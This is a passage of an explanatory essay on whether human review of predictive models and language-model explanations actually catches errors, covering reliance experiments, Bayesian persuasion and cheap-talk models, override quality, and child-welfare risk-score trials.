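*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. Participants first decided alone, then saw advice from a model that was right 70% of the time, and could then revise their decisions. Some saw no explanation of the advice, while others could explore a dashboard of charts, use a scripted chat, or question an assistant that ran on the language model GPT-4. The table gives averages for four of the five groups. It omits the group that used a second version of the scripted chat, which had similar results.

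| | Kept a correct answer when the advice was wrong | Changed a wrong answer when the advice was right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 57% | 35% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 29% | 50% | 65% |
| Scripted chat | 23% | 60% | 67% |
| Language-model chat | 11% | 48% | 63% |

Overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups, but the people who talked to the language model gave up almost all of their correct answers when the advice was wrong. They were also worse than the other groups that received explanations at identifying which facts had mattered most to the model. Because He and colleagues added the language-model group as a follow-up to the comparisons they had registered in advance, the result needs repeating. Still, the fall from 57% to 11% is very large, and a reviewer who gives up a correct judgement no longer works as a safeguard.

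Even a neutrally worded explanation can make people rely more on a prediction. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people predict whether students would pass a course or whether someone's income was above a threshold. The language model GPT-4o supplied predictions that were right about 70% of the time, either alone or with a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation. Participants were about equally accurate in every group. They followed the predictions significantly more often with the neutral explanation than with none, while the extremely persuasive one seems to have made some of them less willing to follow the predictions. In an exploratory analysis, much of the extra reliance came in cases where the prediction was wrong. Participants learned after each case whether they had been right,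 whereas a child-welfare manager may not find out for years, if ever.

Both experiments used models that are now old. Newer ones should make fewer mistakes, but the remaining mistakes wouldn't necessarily be easier to spot. Marusich and colleagues compared their explanations with some from more recent models and didn't expect very different results.

Many studies find that readers like plain-language explanations, and supporters can argue that most reviewers need them because they aren't statisticians and can't use a chart of SHAP contributions. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), adding language-model text to charts raised people's ratings of how well they understood the AI and how much they trusted it. Clinicians in *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* also reported more trust and understanding with each of three types of explanation. These ratings don't show whether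 people understood the AI correctly, because a confident misunderstanding would raise them too. In the loan experiment, the groups given explanations also rated the system as easier to understand and predict than the group without them, but they gave up more of their correct answers.

Studies that measured correct decisions support the reply better. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. People answered 72.5% of the questions correctly with a language model's explanation and 48.5% with only its answer. When the model was wrong, they recovered from the mistake 47.5% of the time with the explanation and 27.5% without it. Lay readers of radiology reports also made more accurate decisions with explanations, according to *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*.

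Machine-written explanations can help specialists too. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only its diagnosis. The researchers conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists catch errors. Their evidence for this is weak, because radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses about 30% of the time, roughly as often as those who saw only the diagnosis. GPT-4 was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases against 75%), although radiologists who saw the reasoning kept their accuracy advantage after a statistical adjustment for this. Radiologists who saw a ranked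 list of five possible diagnoses were about as accurate as those without AI, but when the first diagnosis was wrong, they chose it in 63% to 80% of cases.

Another study of doctors had similarly mixed results. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians who assess skin conditions, without warning them that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong. The model's help made them more accurate overall but also led them to rely on wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people were right only 17% of the time when a wrong answer came with an explanation, less often than when it came without one.

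The most likely reason for the disagreement is that some explanations are much easier to check than others. Someone answering an LSAT question has the whole argument on the page and can find the step that doesn't follow. A radiologist can look at the scan for the feature described in the explanation. With a loan or a child-welfare referral, the evidence that would settle the matter doesn't exist yet. The manager can confirm from the file that the Wards had earlier referrals, but not whether those referrals justify a score of 88%.

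## How far a truthful summary can steer a careful reviewer

Labels and machine-written explanations mislead partly because readers don't know the rule behind them and partly because readers reason badly. Suppose the agency has neither problem. The manager knows exactly what rule the analyst follows when he writes his summaries, and she draws the correct conclusion from every word. The analyst never breaks the rule or writes anything false. He can still get her to investigate twice as many families as she would if she knew the truth, and she will make as many errors as if he had told her nothing.

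Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) proved the general result in *Bayesian Persuasion*. "Bayesian" refers to Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence. Their example is a prosecutor who wants convictions and a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. Both know that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor chooses which witnesses to call and which tests to order, but must report the full outcome honestly.

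With no investigation, the judge would acquit everyone. If the investigation always revealed the truth, she would convict the 30% who are guilty. The prosecutor gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. The judge then convicts 60% of defendants, although she knows that 70% are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

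### The calculation for 1,000 referrals

As before, 200 of the agency's 1,000 referrals would end in harm if nobody acted. The manager thinks a needless investigation and a missed case are equally bad, so she investigates when harm is at least 50% likely. At exactly 50% she is indifferent, and the calculation assumes that she investigates. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (2026) describes it as standard to break ties in favour of the person who sends the message. The analyst knows which referrals are harmful and wants as many investigations as possible, perhaps because his superiors would blame him for a missed case but never for a needless investigation.

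If the intermediary tells the reviewer nothing, every referral looks 20% likely to end in harm, so she investigates none and makes 200 errors, all missed cases. If he tells her the truth, she investigates the 200 harmful referrals and makes no errors.

He does better for himself with a different rule, which he announces in advance. He flags all 200 harmful referrals and a random quarter of the 800 harmless ones, another 200. When the manager sees a flag, she works out that the referral has a 50% chance of being harmful, since 200 of the 400 flagged referrals are, and she investigates. When she sees no flag, she knows the referral is harmless and dismisses it. She investigates 400 families, 200 of them needlessly.

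The reviewer makes 200 errors with the summary and 200 without it. By her own standard, reading the summaries is no better than dismissing every referral, because acting on a flagged referral is exactly as good as dismissing it, and she dismisses the unflagged ones anyway.

The analyst can't push the number above 400. Whatever he writes, her estimates have to average 20% over all the referrals, because 200 in 1,000 really are harmful. If she investigates *x* referrals and thinks each at least 50% likely to be harmful, then

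0.5 × *x* ≤ 200, so *x* ≤ 400.

The reviewer's standard therefore gives her some control over how many families the agency investigates, but the analyst's rule determines which ones. If she acted only at 80%, the analyst could get at most 250 investigations, and if she acted at 25%, he could get up to 800.

Every statement in these summaries is true. The analyst could print "50% risk" beside each flag and "0% risk" beside the rest, and an auditor who later compared the figures with what happened would find both correct. Statisticians call such predictions calibrated. An agency that audits its summaries only for calibration could therefore approve one that does not help the manager. *Persuasive Calibration* (2025) connects calibration to persuasion by proving that a problem about persuasive predictions is equivalent to a variant of Kamenica and Gentzkow's model.

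Real analysts don't know the truth about every family, but Kamenica and Gentzkow point out that the argument works just as well with the best information the analyst could get. In the running example, that information is the model's output, which flags 250 referrals that are 60% likely to be harmful and leaves 750 that are about 7% likely. The analyst could add 57 of the unflagged referrals at random and tell the manager only that these 307 are the worrying ones. Half of them would be harmful, so she would investigate them all. She would make about 200 errors, compared with 150 if he had passed on the output unchanged.

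### Adding an independent check

If the manager phones a health visitor, she gets evidence of her own. The health visitor's answer is right 80% of the time for harmful and harmless referrals alike, and its errors are independent of the analyst's choices. Because the analyst's flags leave the manager exactly undecided, even weak evidence would be useful to her.

Suppose first that the analyst again knows the truth and keeps his old rule. He flags 200 harmful referrals and 200 harmless ones. The health visitor is worried about 160 of the harmful ones and 40 of the harmless ones. A flagged referral that worries her is 80% likely to be harmful (160/200), so the manager investigates it. One that doesn't worry her is 20% likely to be harmful, so the manager dismisses it. The manager now investigates 40 harmless referrals and dismisses 40 harmful ones, for a total of 80 errors, so the check seems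 to have helped.

It has also cut the analyst's investigations from 400 to 200, so he has a reason to change his rule. He could flag fewer harmless referrals, so that a flag convinces the manager whatever the health visitor thinks. If he flagged 200 harmful and 50 harmless referrals, the reassuring answers would cover 40 of each, so 50% of the flagged referrals with reassuring answers would still be harmful. The manager would investigate all 250.

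He does better still by reporting nothing. The health visitor worries about 160 of the 200 harmful referrals and 160 of the 800 harmless ones. A worried answer therefore means a 50% chance of harm, and the manager investigates all 320. A reassuring answer means a chance of about 6%, and she dismisses the rest. She makes 160 needless investigations and misses 40 cases, which brings her back to 200 errors.

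| What the analyst reports | Investigations | Needless | Missed | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Without the check* | | | | |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| Flags on 200 harmful and 200 harmless | 400 | 200 | 0 | 200 |
| *With the check* | | | | |
| Flags on 200 harmful and 200 harmless | 200 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| Flags on 200 harmful and 50 harmless | 250 | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Nothing | 320 | 160 | 40 | 200 |

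The analyst's silence works because the old summary was useful in one respect, which was clearing 600 harmless referrals. The health visitor would wrongly worry about 120 of them, but the manager would ignore her concerns because he or she knew from the summary that those referrals were harmless. Once the analyst stops clearing them, the manager investigates all 120.

The figures depend only slightly on the reviewer acting at exactly 50%. If she required a little more than 50%, the analyst could truthfully clear ten harmless referrals and say nothing about the other 990. She would then investigate 318 and make 198 errors.

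A better check helps. If the health visitor were right 90% of the time, the manager would make 100 errors, whether she had no summary or one written under the rule that suited the analyst best. The whole improvement would therefore come from the health visitor.

The manager therefore needs the output as well as a check. Suppose she sees which 250 referrals the model flagged and phones the health visitor about all 1,000, and the model and the health visitor err independently. Her best policy is to investigate only when the model flagged the referral and the health visitor is worried, which happens in 120 harmful cases and 20 harmless ones. She misses 80 harmful cases, so she makes 100 errors in total. She would make 150 errors relying on the model alone and 200 relying on the health visitor alone. If an analyst hides the output to get more investigations, the manager loses that improvement,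 however well she reasons.

### When the analyst can't commit to a rule

The analyst has power in these examples because he promises to flag only a quarter of the harmless referrals and the manager can rely on him to do it. Kamenica and Gentzkow defend this assumption with cases where something holds the sender to a rule. American prosecutors must disclose important evidence that favours the accused, schools publish grading policies, and researchers register clinical trials before they enrol patients. Wolitzky (2024) calls the assumption "often inappropriate" in *Lecture 4*, a set of teaching slides from MIT. The assumption fits labelling software, whose cut-offs the agency can publish, much better than it fits people like the Dutch intelligence officers, who chose afresh each week.

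An analyst who decides case by case will find it hard to keep to his own rule. When a harmless referral arrives, only a flag will get him an investigation, so he flags it. The manager expects him to flag everything, so she learns nothing from a flag, returns to her original 20% estimate, and investigates nobody. Economists call costless messages that nobody can verify or enforce *cheap talk*, and an outcome in which they carry no information a *babbling equilibrium*. Wolitzky notes that babbling is the only possible outcome when the sender always wants the same action.

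The analyst loses 400 investigations because he cannot commit himself in advance, so he might welcome a published rule or an automatic label more than the manager does. If the manager has the health visitor's opinion, though, the analyst loses nothing, because his best policy is then to stay silent, which he can do without making a promise.

Most analysts probably want something closer to what the manager wants. Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied such partly shared goals in *Strategic Information Transmission*. Suppose the manager must decide how many hours an investigator should spend on each family. The right number is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 20, and only the analyst knows it. The manager wants to choose the right number, but the analyst always wants her to choose two hours more. For both of them, each additional hour away from the number they want is worse than the last.

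The analyst can't credibly report the exact figure. If the manager believed him, he would add two hours to it, so she would learn to subtract two, and he would add more. But he can credibly say either "light" or "heavy", with the line at six hours. A "light" family needs between 0 and 6 hours, so the manager gives it 3. A "heavy" one needs between 6 and 20, so she gives it 13. For a family that needs exactly 6, the analyst would like 8, which is five hours from both 3 and 13. Below the line he prefers 3 and above it he prefers 13, so he has no reason to lie.

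The report is honest but very coarse. He could credibly use three categories if he wanted only one extra hour, but could convey nothing if he wanted five or more. So a vague briefing may be the most a reader can believe from someone with different aims. Ordering him to be more precise wouldn't change his incentives.

The analyst's position changes if he can withhold evidence but can't falsify it. *Signaling Games* (2007) gives the example of a pianist who can show how well she plays but can't prove that she plays no better, because listeners may suspect her of playing badly on purpose. An analyst who wants investigations will attach his proof to every harmful referral. If the manager knows that he always has proof when a referral is harmful, she can dismiss every referral without proof and make no errors.

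This protection fails if the analyst also controls what evidence exists. In a version of Kamenica and Gentzkow's model, the sender chooses an investigation openly, sees the result privately and may then conceal it but not falsify it. The outcomes are the same as when he reports everything. The manager can hold a missing model output against the analyst because the output exists whether or not he wants it to, but if he chooses not to order a home visit, there is no missing result to hold against him.

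Commitment should therefore make a sender's reports more informative when nobody can verify them and less informative when somebody can. Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego (2022), in *Rules and Commitment in Communication*, tested this in a laboratory and found that people broadly responded in the predicted directions. But some senders revealed too much when their messages were verifiable and too little when they weren't, which the researchers call "commitment blindness". So verifiable evidence may protect a real manager better than the theory implies.

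The limit of 400 investigations also holds without commitment, provided the manager understands how the analyst behaves. If she doesn't, he can do much more harm. Suppose she believes that every flag comes from the model and is 60% likely to be right, while the analyst flags 600 referrals, including all 200 harmful ones. She would investigate all 600 and make 400 errors, twice as many as with no summary. She could discover the problem if she knew that the agency has only 200 harmful referrals and thought to compare that total with the 360 she would expect among the flags (60% of 600).

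### Shared aims and honest simplification

The problem disappears if the analyst and the manager agree completely. If the analyst knows the truth and thinks a needless investigation is even slightly worse than none, he will flag only the 200 harmful referrals.

Partial agreement between the analyst and the manager may not reduce this steering. In Crawford and Sobel's model, the analyst can convey more when their aims are closer. But when he commits in advance to a rule for what he reports, closer aims can lead him to convey less. If the manager becomes more willing to investigate and lowers her standard from 50% to 25%, her aims move closer to those of an analyst who always wants action, but he can now flag 800 referrals instead of 400 and tell her less about each. In the Aghion-Tirole model, too, closer agreement can leave a superior less informed.

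An agency may also steer its reviewer for defensible reasons. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, considers a social worker who investigates too little because he finds investigating burdensome, but who has information the model lacks. Suppose the director wants an investigation whenever the risk is above 50%, and the manager acts only above 55%. If the manager sees the scores, she will dismiss a family at 52%. If she instead sees only a red label on every family above 50%, and the average risk of those families is 60%, she will investigate them all.

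Xu finds that the most informative algorithm can be the wrong choice for an organisation in this position, and that requiring a person to decide can make some decisions worse than leaving the person out. The director may be right about the families, but he could have got the same result by forbidding the manager to dismiss a red case, and then nobody would have said she was deciding. *Persuasion Meets Delegation* (2019) proves that, for certain classes of problem, limiting what people know and limiting what they may choose are strategically equivalent.

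An analyst can steer the manager without intending to. One who fully shares her aims might flag every family with an earlier referral, hoping to save her time without missing a child. These flags happen to cover all 200 harmful referrals and 200 harmless ones. She sees the same 400 flags, again puts the chance of harm in each flagged case at 50%, and makes the same 200 errors as she did with the analyst who wanted more investigations.

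The manager can at least ask this analyst for details, since he has no reason to hide them, but asking won't help if he never looked any further. In Pei's *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2015), the sender first chooses how much to find out, and may then pass on everything he knows while knowing little. If the analyst checked only for earlier referrals, he could answer every question honestly and still have nothing to add. The manager would have to go back to the model's output or the family's file herself.

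## Whether reviewers depart from the output when it is wrong

Suppose the manager goes back to the model's output and the family's file without relying on an analyst's interpretation. The third premise is that she can then tell when the output is wrong and departs from it in those cases. Override counts are the easiest evidence to collect, but they don't show whether reviewers overrode the right cases.

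### Override rate and override quality

The *override rate* is the share of recommendations that a reviewer rejects. *Override quality* is the share of those rejections that are correct. In the running example, the model flags 250 referrals, 150 of them correctly. Suppose a manager rejects 25 of the flags, an override rate of 10%, and otherwise follows the model. If she picks the 25 at random, about 10 will be false alarms and 15 will be correct flags, because 40% of the flags are false alarms. A discerning manager might pick 20 false alarms and 5 correct flags.

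| | False alarms | Missed cases | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows every flag | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Rejects 25 flags at random | 90 | 65 | 155 |
| Rejects 25 flags with discernment | 80 | 55 | 135 |

The two managers who reject flags have the same override rate, but one adds 5 errors and the other removes 15.

If both kinds of error are equally bad, a manager improves on the model only when more than half of her rejections are right. If a missed case is four times as bad as a needless investigation, even the discerning manager does only as well as the model, because the 5 children she misses offset the 20 families she spares a needless investigation.

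Overriding the model in the other direction is harder. Of the 750 unflagged referrals, 50 would end in harm. Suppose a manager investigates 40 of the unflagged referrals and finds harm in 10. Her success rate of 25% is nearly four times what she would get by chance, so she is clearly using information that the model lacks. Yet she has removed 10 errors and added 30. Unless a missed case is more than three times as bad as a needless visit, she would have done better to leave all 40 alone.

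An organisation can count overrides from its own records, but to judge their quality it has to know what would have happened otherwise. If the manager dismisses a flagged family and hears nothing more, the child may be safe, or may have been harmed without anyone noticing.

### Following the output too much or too little

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other evidence shows it to be wrong. A manager with this bias might investigate a flagged family even though the file shows the caller gave the wrong address. The opposite tendency is *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to follow algorithmic recommendations. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a risk tool, says this aversion is usually explained by a lack of confidence in such systems, and argues that experiments have neglected the organisations people work in.

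People are prone both to accepting wrong outputs and to rejecting correct ones, according to In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI*, an overview by psychologists, and reviewers sometimes introduce errors into outputs that were accurate. A manager who accepted a bad flag and rejected a good one would have a moderate override rate, which could look reassuring even though she was wrong both times.

Some reviewers notice errors. In Allegheny County, a technical fault caused the software to miscalculate some of the model's inputs, so call screeners saw wrong scores in some cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that the screeners were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The screeners could also see the family's records, and a badly wrong score would have looked inconsistent with those records.

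Reviewers did worse when the error was discrimination. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI that was either discriminatory or programmed to be fair. The researchers report in a conference abstract that the professionals followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not the AI was biased.

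These reviewers rejected nearly half of the AI's recommendations, so they weren't rubber-stamping them. But they were no more likely to reject recommendations from the discriminatory system. Suppose a biased system makes 100 recommendations, 20 of them discriminatory, and a reviewer rejects 45% regardless of whether they are discriminatory. She would reject 9 of the discriminatory recommendations and accept the other 11, and she would also reject 36 of the 80 that weren't discriminatory.

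The equal rates don't prove that the professionals chose at random in this way, because they could have rejected different recommendations from each system and arrived at the same total. But a bank that monitored only the override rate would have had no warning that its system discriminated. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore argues that fairness takes more than human checks on the AI's suggestions.

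Bias may be especially hard for a reviewer to catch because it often shows only across many cases. A recommendation to reject one woman can look reasonable. To see that the system rejects women more often than equally qualified men, a reviewer would have to compare dozens of applications, which is a different task from deciding on a single one.

### How child welfare workers discussed the scores

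The closest look at what reviewers do when they disagree with a model comes from Douglas County, Colorado. For *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) transcribed 41 meetings in which teams of caseworkers discussed 207 reports of maltreatment. Most earlier research relied on interviews, invented cases or records of final decisions.

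The county's model, like Allegheny County's, predicted removal from home within two years on a scale from 1 to 20. It used 460 facts from welfare records. The county randomly chose which teams saw the scores. The teams first read the family's history and the new report, discussed them and reached an assessment. They were supposed to look at the score and take it into account only after that. They spent an average of about 12 minutes on a report, including less than three on the initial discussion.

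When the score agreed with their assessment, the caseworkers said so and moved on. Eiermann and colleagues never saw anyone question a score that supported the team's view. If a team had wrongly decided to dismiss a report and the score was also too low, the agreement would have made the dismissal look safer.

The caseworkers had little use for scores in the middle of the scale. One called a 12 "a very neutral number", another called middling scores useless, and a team that was unsure about a complicated case reacted to an 8 with indifference. A score of 8 meant a chance of removal below 5%, compared with 35% for a score of 20. These percentages were on the screen, but the caseworkers discussed only the score. They may have assumed that a case ranked in the middle had a medium risk of removal.

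Ignoring such a score can still be sensible. The predicted risks differed only moderately across the middle of the scale, and the history of a family with an average score gives no strong reason to decide either way. The team then has to rely on the new report, which the model hadn't used.

Teams discussed scores most when they contradicted the team's own judgment, but mainly to explain why the score was wrong. They often said that the model relied too heavily on the family's past. A caseworker pointed out that a child injured in a fight with the mother would have scored 1 if the family had had no history, because the model had no information about the injury. In another case, a team dismissed a report despite a score of 19 because the problems in the family's record were old and the agency had already investigated them.

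Caseworkers also suspected that the model put too much weight on particular facts, such as a parent's drinking. They cared less about whether a parent drank than about whether the parent drove the child while drunk. And they knew about family circumstances that the model didn't account for, such as which parent the child was staying with, whether a social worker was already involved, and whether the person making the report was going through a bitter divorce.

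Several of these reasons were good. The model didn't use the current report, so a caseworker who set aside a low score because of a fresh injury was using evidence the model lacked. Others were guesses, such as some caseworkers' belief that a parent's criminal record raised the score, although the model had no data on criminal records. A team can also explain away almost any unwelcome score by saying that the model overrates history, whether or not the score is right.

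A high score changed the decision in only two cases. One report alleged physical abuse but lacked important details, and the team had decided to dismiss it. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker argued that they couldn't rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. The other report alleged sexual abuse of a child who already had an open case. A caseworker was uncomfortable dismissing it because of its score of 20 and asked the colleagues handling the open case to include the new allegation.

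Eiermann and colleagues found no statistically significant association between scores and decisions (p = 0.72). With only about 200 reports, the estimate is rough and compatible with a top score tripling the odds of an investigation compared with a bottom one. The transcripts are stronger evidence that the caseworkers rarely changed their minds, but they come from one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew researchers were recording them. The study also has no data on what later happened to the children, so it can't establish whether the teams were right not to change their minds.

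### Whether ignoring a score is control

The Douglas County teams controlled their decisions, because they formed a view before they saw the score and that view nearly always prevailed. Reviewers don't have to consider a score and then overrule it to control a decision. For example, a judge who studies the defendant's case but never opens the risk report controls the decision.

But a reviewer can control the decision without being a check on the model. If she ignores the output, she will sometimes depart from it when it is wrong, but only because her own opinion happens to differ, and the third premise requires more than that. If the agency tells the public that a person catches the model's mistakes, but that person never uses the model, the agency is running an ordinary human decision process.

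Whether ignoring the model is harmful depends on how good the manager's judgement is. In the running example, a manager who ignores the model and is right about 800 of the 1,000 referrals makes 200 errors, while the model makes 150. She has complete control, but the children are worse off than if she had followed the model. Reviewers may also ignore advice selectively. *Ghosting the Machine* cites research from Kentucky in which judges disregarded recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. Those judges exercised discretion, but their use of it should not count in favour of human review.

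### What happened when agencies tested the scores

A randomised trial in another Colorado county suggests that a score can improve decisions even if reviewers don't follow it. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) studied 4,681 children reported to the child-protection agency between November 2020 and March 2022. For a randomly chosen subset of the families, the teams that decided which reports to investigate could see a score from a similar model. The teams knew about the trial and didn't have to consult the score.

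Among the 3,431 children whose hospital records Grimon and Mills analysed, there were 21 injury-related admissions per 100 children without the score and about 15 with it, a fall of 29%. The data are consistent with a true fall of anywhere from about 6% to 51%. After registering their plan, Grimon and Mills decided to restrict the hospital analysis to children from the trial's first year, although they report that the result holds for the full sample.

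The teams investigated about 30% of reports with or without the score and, surprisingly, didn't investigate high-scoring children more often when they could see it. With the score, they chose different children to investigate, and the share found to have an injury rose from about 6% to 11%. Later harm was also lower among the children they didn't investigate.

Teams in the trial that dismissed a report about a child with a score of 20 were in effect disagreeing with the model. They did so about as often whether or not they could see the score, but they may have chosen better which reports to dismiss when they could see it. Without the score, the children whose reports they dismissed went on to suffer much more harm than average. These children did much better when teams could see the score, although the difference at that one score could be due to chance (p = 0.07).

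Grimon and Mills looked for an explanation in the teams' notes. With the score, teams were somewhat more likely to mention all the children in the family and who had custody. For families with higher scores, they also used words such as "new" and "prior" more often. The score summarised the family's history, which may have let the teams focus more on what was new in the report. Word counts from meeting notes are only suggestive evidence of what people were thinking, but the pattern fits the fact that the model had no information about the current allegation.

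Grimon and Mills also estimated what would have happened if the model alone had chosen the same number of families. Even under assumptions that favoured the model, children would have done no better than when teams used the score, and the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The model alone would have sent investigators to more Hispanic and low-income families. Without the score, teams were far more likely to investigate low-scoring Black children than other low-scoring children. The score seems to have reduced this disparity, but the trial included only 170 Black children, which limits both findings.

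This is hard to reconcile with Douglas County, where teams changed only two decisions in 207 reports, which could hardly have reduced injuries by much. The order of work may explain the difference. Douglas County's teams settled on an assessment before looking at the score, which left them defending a position. In the trial, someone read out the score after the report and before the team deliberated. Nobody has tested this explanation by varying the order, and the studies also measured different things. A transcript shows when someone announces a change of mind, but it doesn't show the influence of a score that directs a team's attention early on.

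Other recent evidence from child protection is mixed. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and gave them more services, with little change for lower-risk children. Repeat reports of maltreatment also fell. Some of that fall might reflect the foster placements, since neighbours and teachers have less to report about parents whose child has left home.

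Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, found nearly the reverse in a large county in the western United States. The county's software could display scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones, which let them compare the two across about 130,000 observations. The scores led teams to investigate fewer low-risk reports but did not change whether they investigated higher-risk ones. The effects were small and faded with time. Vaithianathan also led the development of the tool in Grimon and Mills's trial, which makes her report of modest effects more credible.

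People in all these offices used a score to help them decide, but the score changed different decisions in each office. A finding that reviewers in one county use a model well is therefore weak evidence that reviewers in another county do.

### How accurate people and models are together

Outside child protection, the main evidence up to 2024 was discouraging. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI did worse than the better of the two working alone. Combining them tended to improve performance when people were better than the AI at the task, and to reduce it when the AI was better. According to MIT Sloan's account of the research, combinations were more promising for creating content.

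The benchmark is demanding because a person can benefit from an AI's help and still perform worse than the AI. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on AI and judicial decisions, describes a 2019 experiment in which people who received an algorithm's recommendations made more accurate predictions than people who didn't, but much less accurate ones than the algorithm.

It is difficult for a manager and a model together to be more accurate than the better of the two alone. Suppose the model is right on 850 of the 1,000 referrals and the manager, working alone, would be right on 800. They disagree on 150, and the model is right on 100 of those. If she always follows the model, she is right on 850 referrals. If she settles the disagreements by tossing a coin, she can expect to be right on 825. To do better than the model, she has to settle more than two-thirds of the disagreements correctly,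 which means recognising many of the cases in which her first judgement was wrong.

People can learn when to depart from the output only if they find out who was right, and in most of the experiments they never did. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis. A typical study had one session, about 30 cases and no practice. Only 10 of the 74 included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

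When participants received both explanations and feedback, the human and algorithm together tended to do better than the better of the two alone, by 0.30 standard deviations (a measure of how widely results typically spread). With explanations but no feedback, they did worse by 0.31. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. This is a plausible answer to the pessimism about human review, but so far it is only a pattern across studies. None of the 74 studies compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment, and those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways.

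By the same reasoning, a more accurate model leaves a reviewer fewer errors to catch, and she needs better evidence to justify overruling it. A reviewer who could improve on a model that is right 70% of the time may do harm if she overrules just as often when the model is right 95% of the time.

### What separates good overriders from bad ones

An average can hide large differences between reviewers. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges in a large American city who received an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. Nobody learns what a detained defendant would have done if released, but because judges received cases more or less at random, the researchers could use the decisions of lenient judges to estimate how the defendants whom stricter judges detained would have behaved.

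They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70% of defendants, the algorithm released the 70% it rated lowest risk. This separates a judge's skill at choosing whom to release from her views on how many to release.

The algorithm would have done better than 90% of the judges. On average, their overrides raised the rate at which defendants missed court or were arrested again by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges would have done at least as well by choosing their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm. *Man and machine* cautions that the study covered only 62 judges, and treats the lessons from this last group, about six people, as suggestive.

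Judges who overrode the algorithm well did so about as often as those who overrode it badly, at similar risk levels and for defendants who looked similar on paper. The two groups had similar experience and political affiliations, although the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The difference seems to have been how they used information that the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the worse ones gave more to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also put too much weight on facts that predicted little, such as an out-of-state address.

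So extra information helps only a reviewer who knows how much weight to give it. The child-protection teams in Grimon and Mills's trial had an advantage because they knew what the model used, and the most important thing it lacked was the report they had just read. A caseworker who doesn't know what the model uses can easily go wrong when combining the score with her own evidence. Suppose a father has a conviction for assault. If she wrongly assumes that the score already includes it, as some people in Douglas County might have done, she won't add it herself, and it won't affect the decision.

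Feedback in real offices can be misleading as well as scarce, since judges learn outcomes only for the defendants they release. Angelova and colleagues found that after someone on release was arrested for serious violence, the worse judges became much more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants, even though the arrest provided almost no information about those defendants. In the experiments that gave feedback, by contrast, participants learned the right answer in ordinary cases as well as memorable ones.

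The evidence on time is less direct. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the score helped almost entirely in complicated cases, including those that teams discussed for at least 15 minutes. The score didn't noticeably shorten the discussions, so the teams probably spent the time differently. This doesn't prove that longer discussions would improve overrides elsewhere, because the teams talked longest about the hardest cases. But a reviewer who has only a minute is unlikely to find an error, even if the file contains evidence of it.

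Reviewers also need to be able to disagree without being punished. Managers in the trial encouraged teams to consult the score but didn't monitor whether they did, and teams faced no professional consequences for not consulting it. In Douglas County, one team worried that a supervisor would reverse its decision to dismiss a report "because of the score". The scores changed two decisions there, both towards doing more, as one would expect from people who fear missing a case more than making a needless visit.

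The fear of blame that Albright describes in judges could affect the manager too. She may investigate all 250 flagged families, including the 20 that she could see were false alarms, because she would face hard questions if she dismissed a flag and the child were later hurt.

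## How trust and reliance change with use

The fourth premise is that the reviewer keeps catching the system's errors as she gets used to it. Most evidence on overrides comes from single laboratory sessions or from the first year or two after a launch. It doesn't show how the manager will respond to her two-thousandth briefing, when she has a settled opinion of the system that its performance may no longer justify.

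### Trust in the model, trust in the analyst, and reliance

Trust is the belief that a system will serve well, and reliance is acting on its advice. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), users make a decision alone, revise it after seeing an AI's advice, learn who was right, and then rate their trust from 0 to 10. The revision shows how much they relied on that piece of advice, while the rating measures the trust they carry into the next case.

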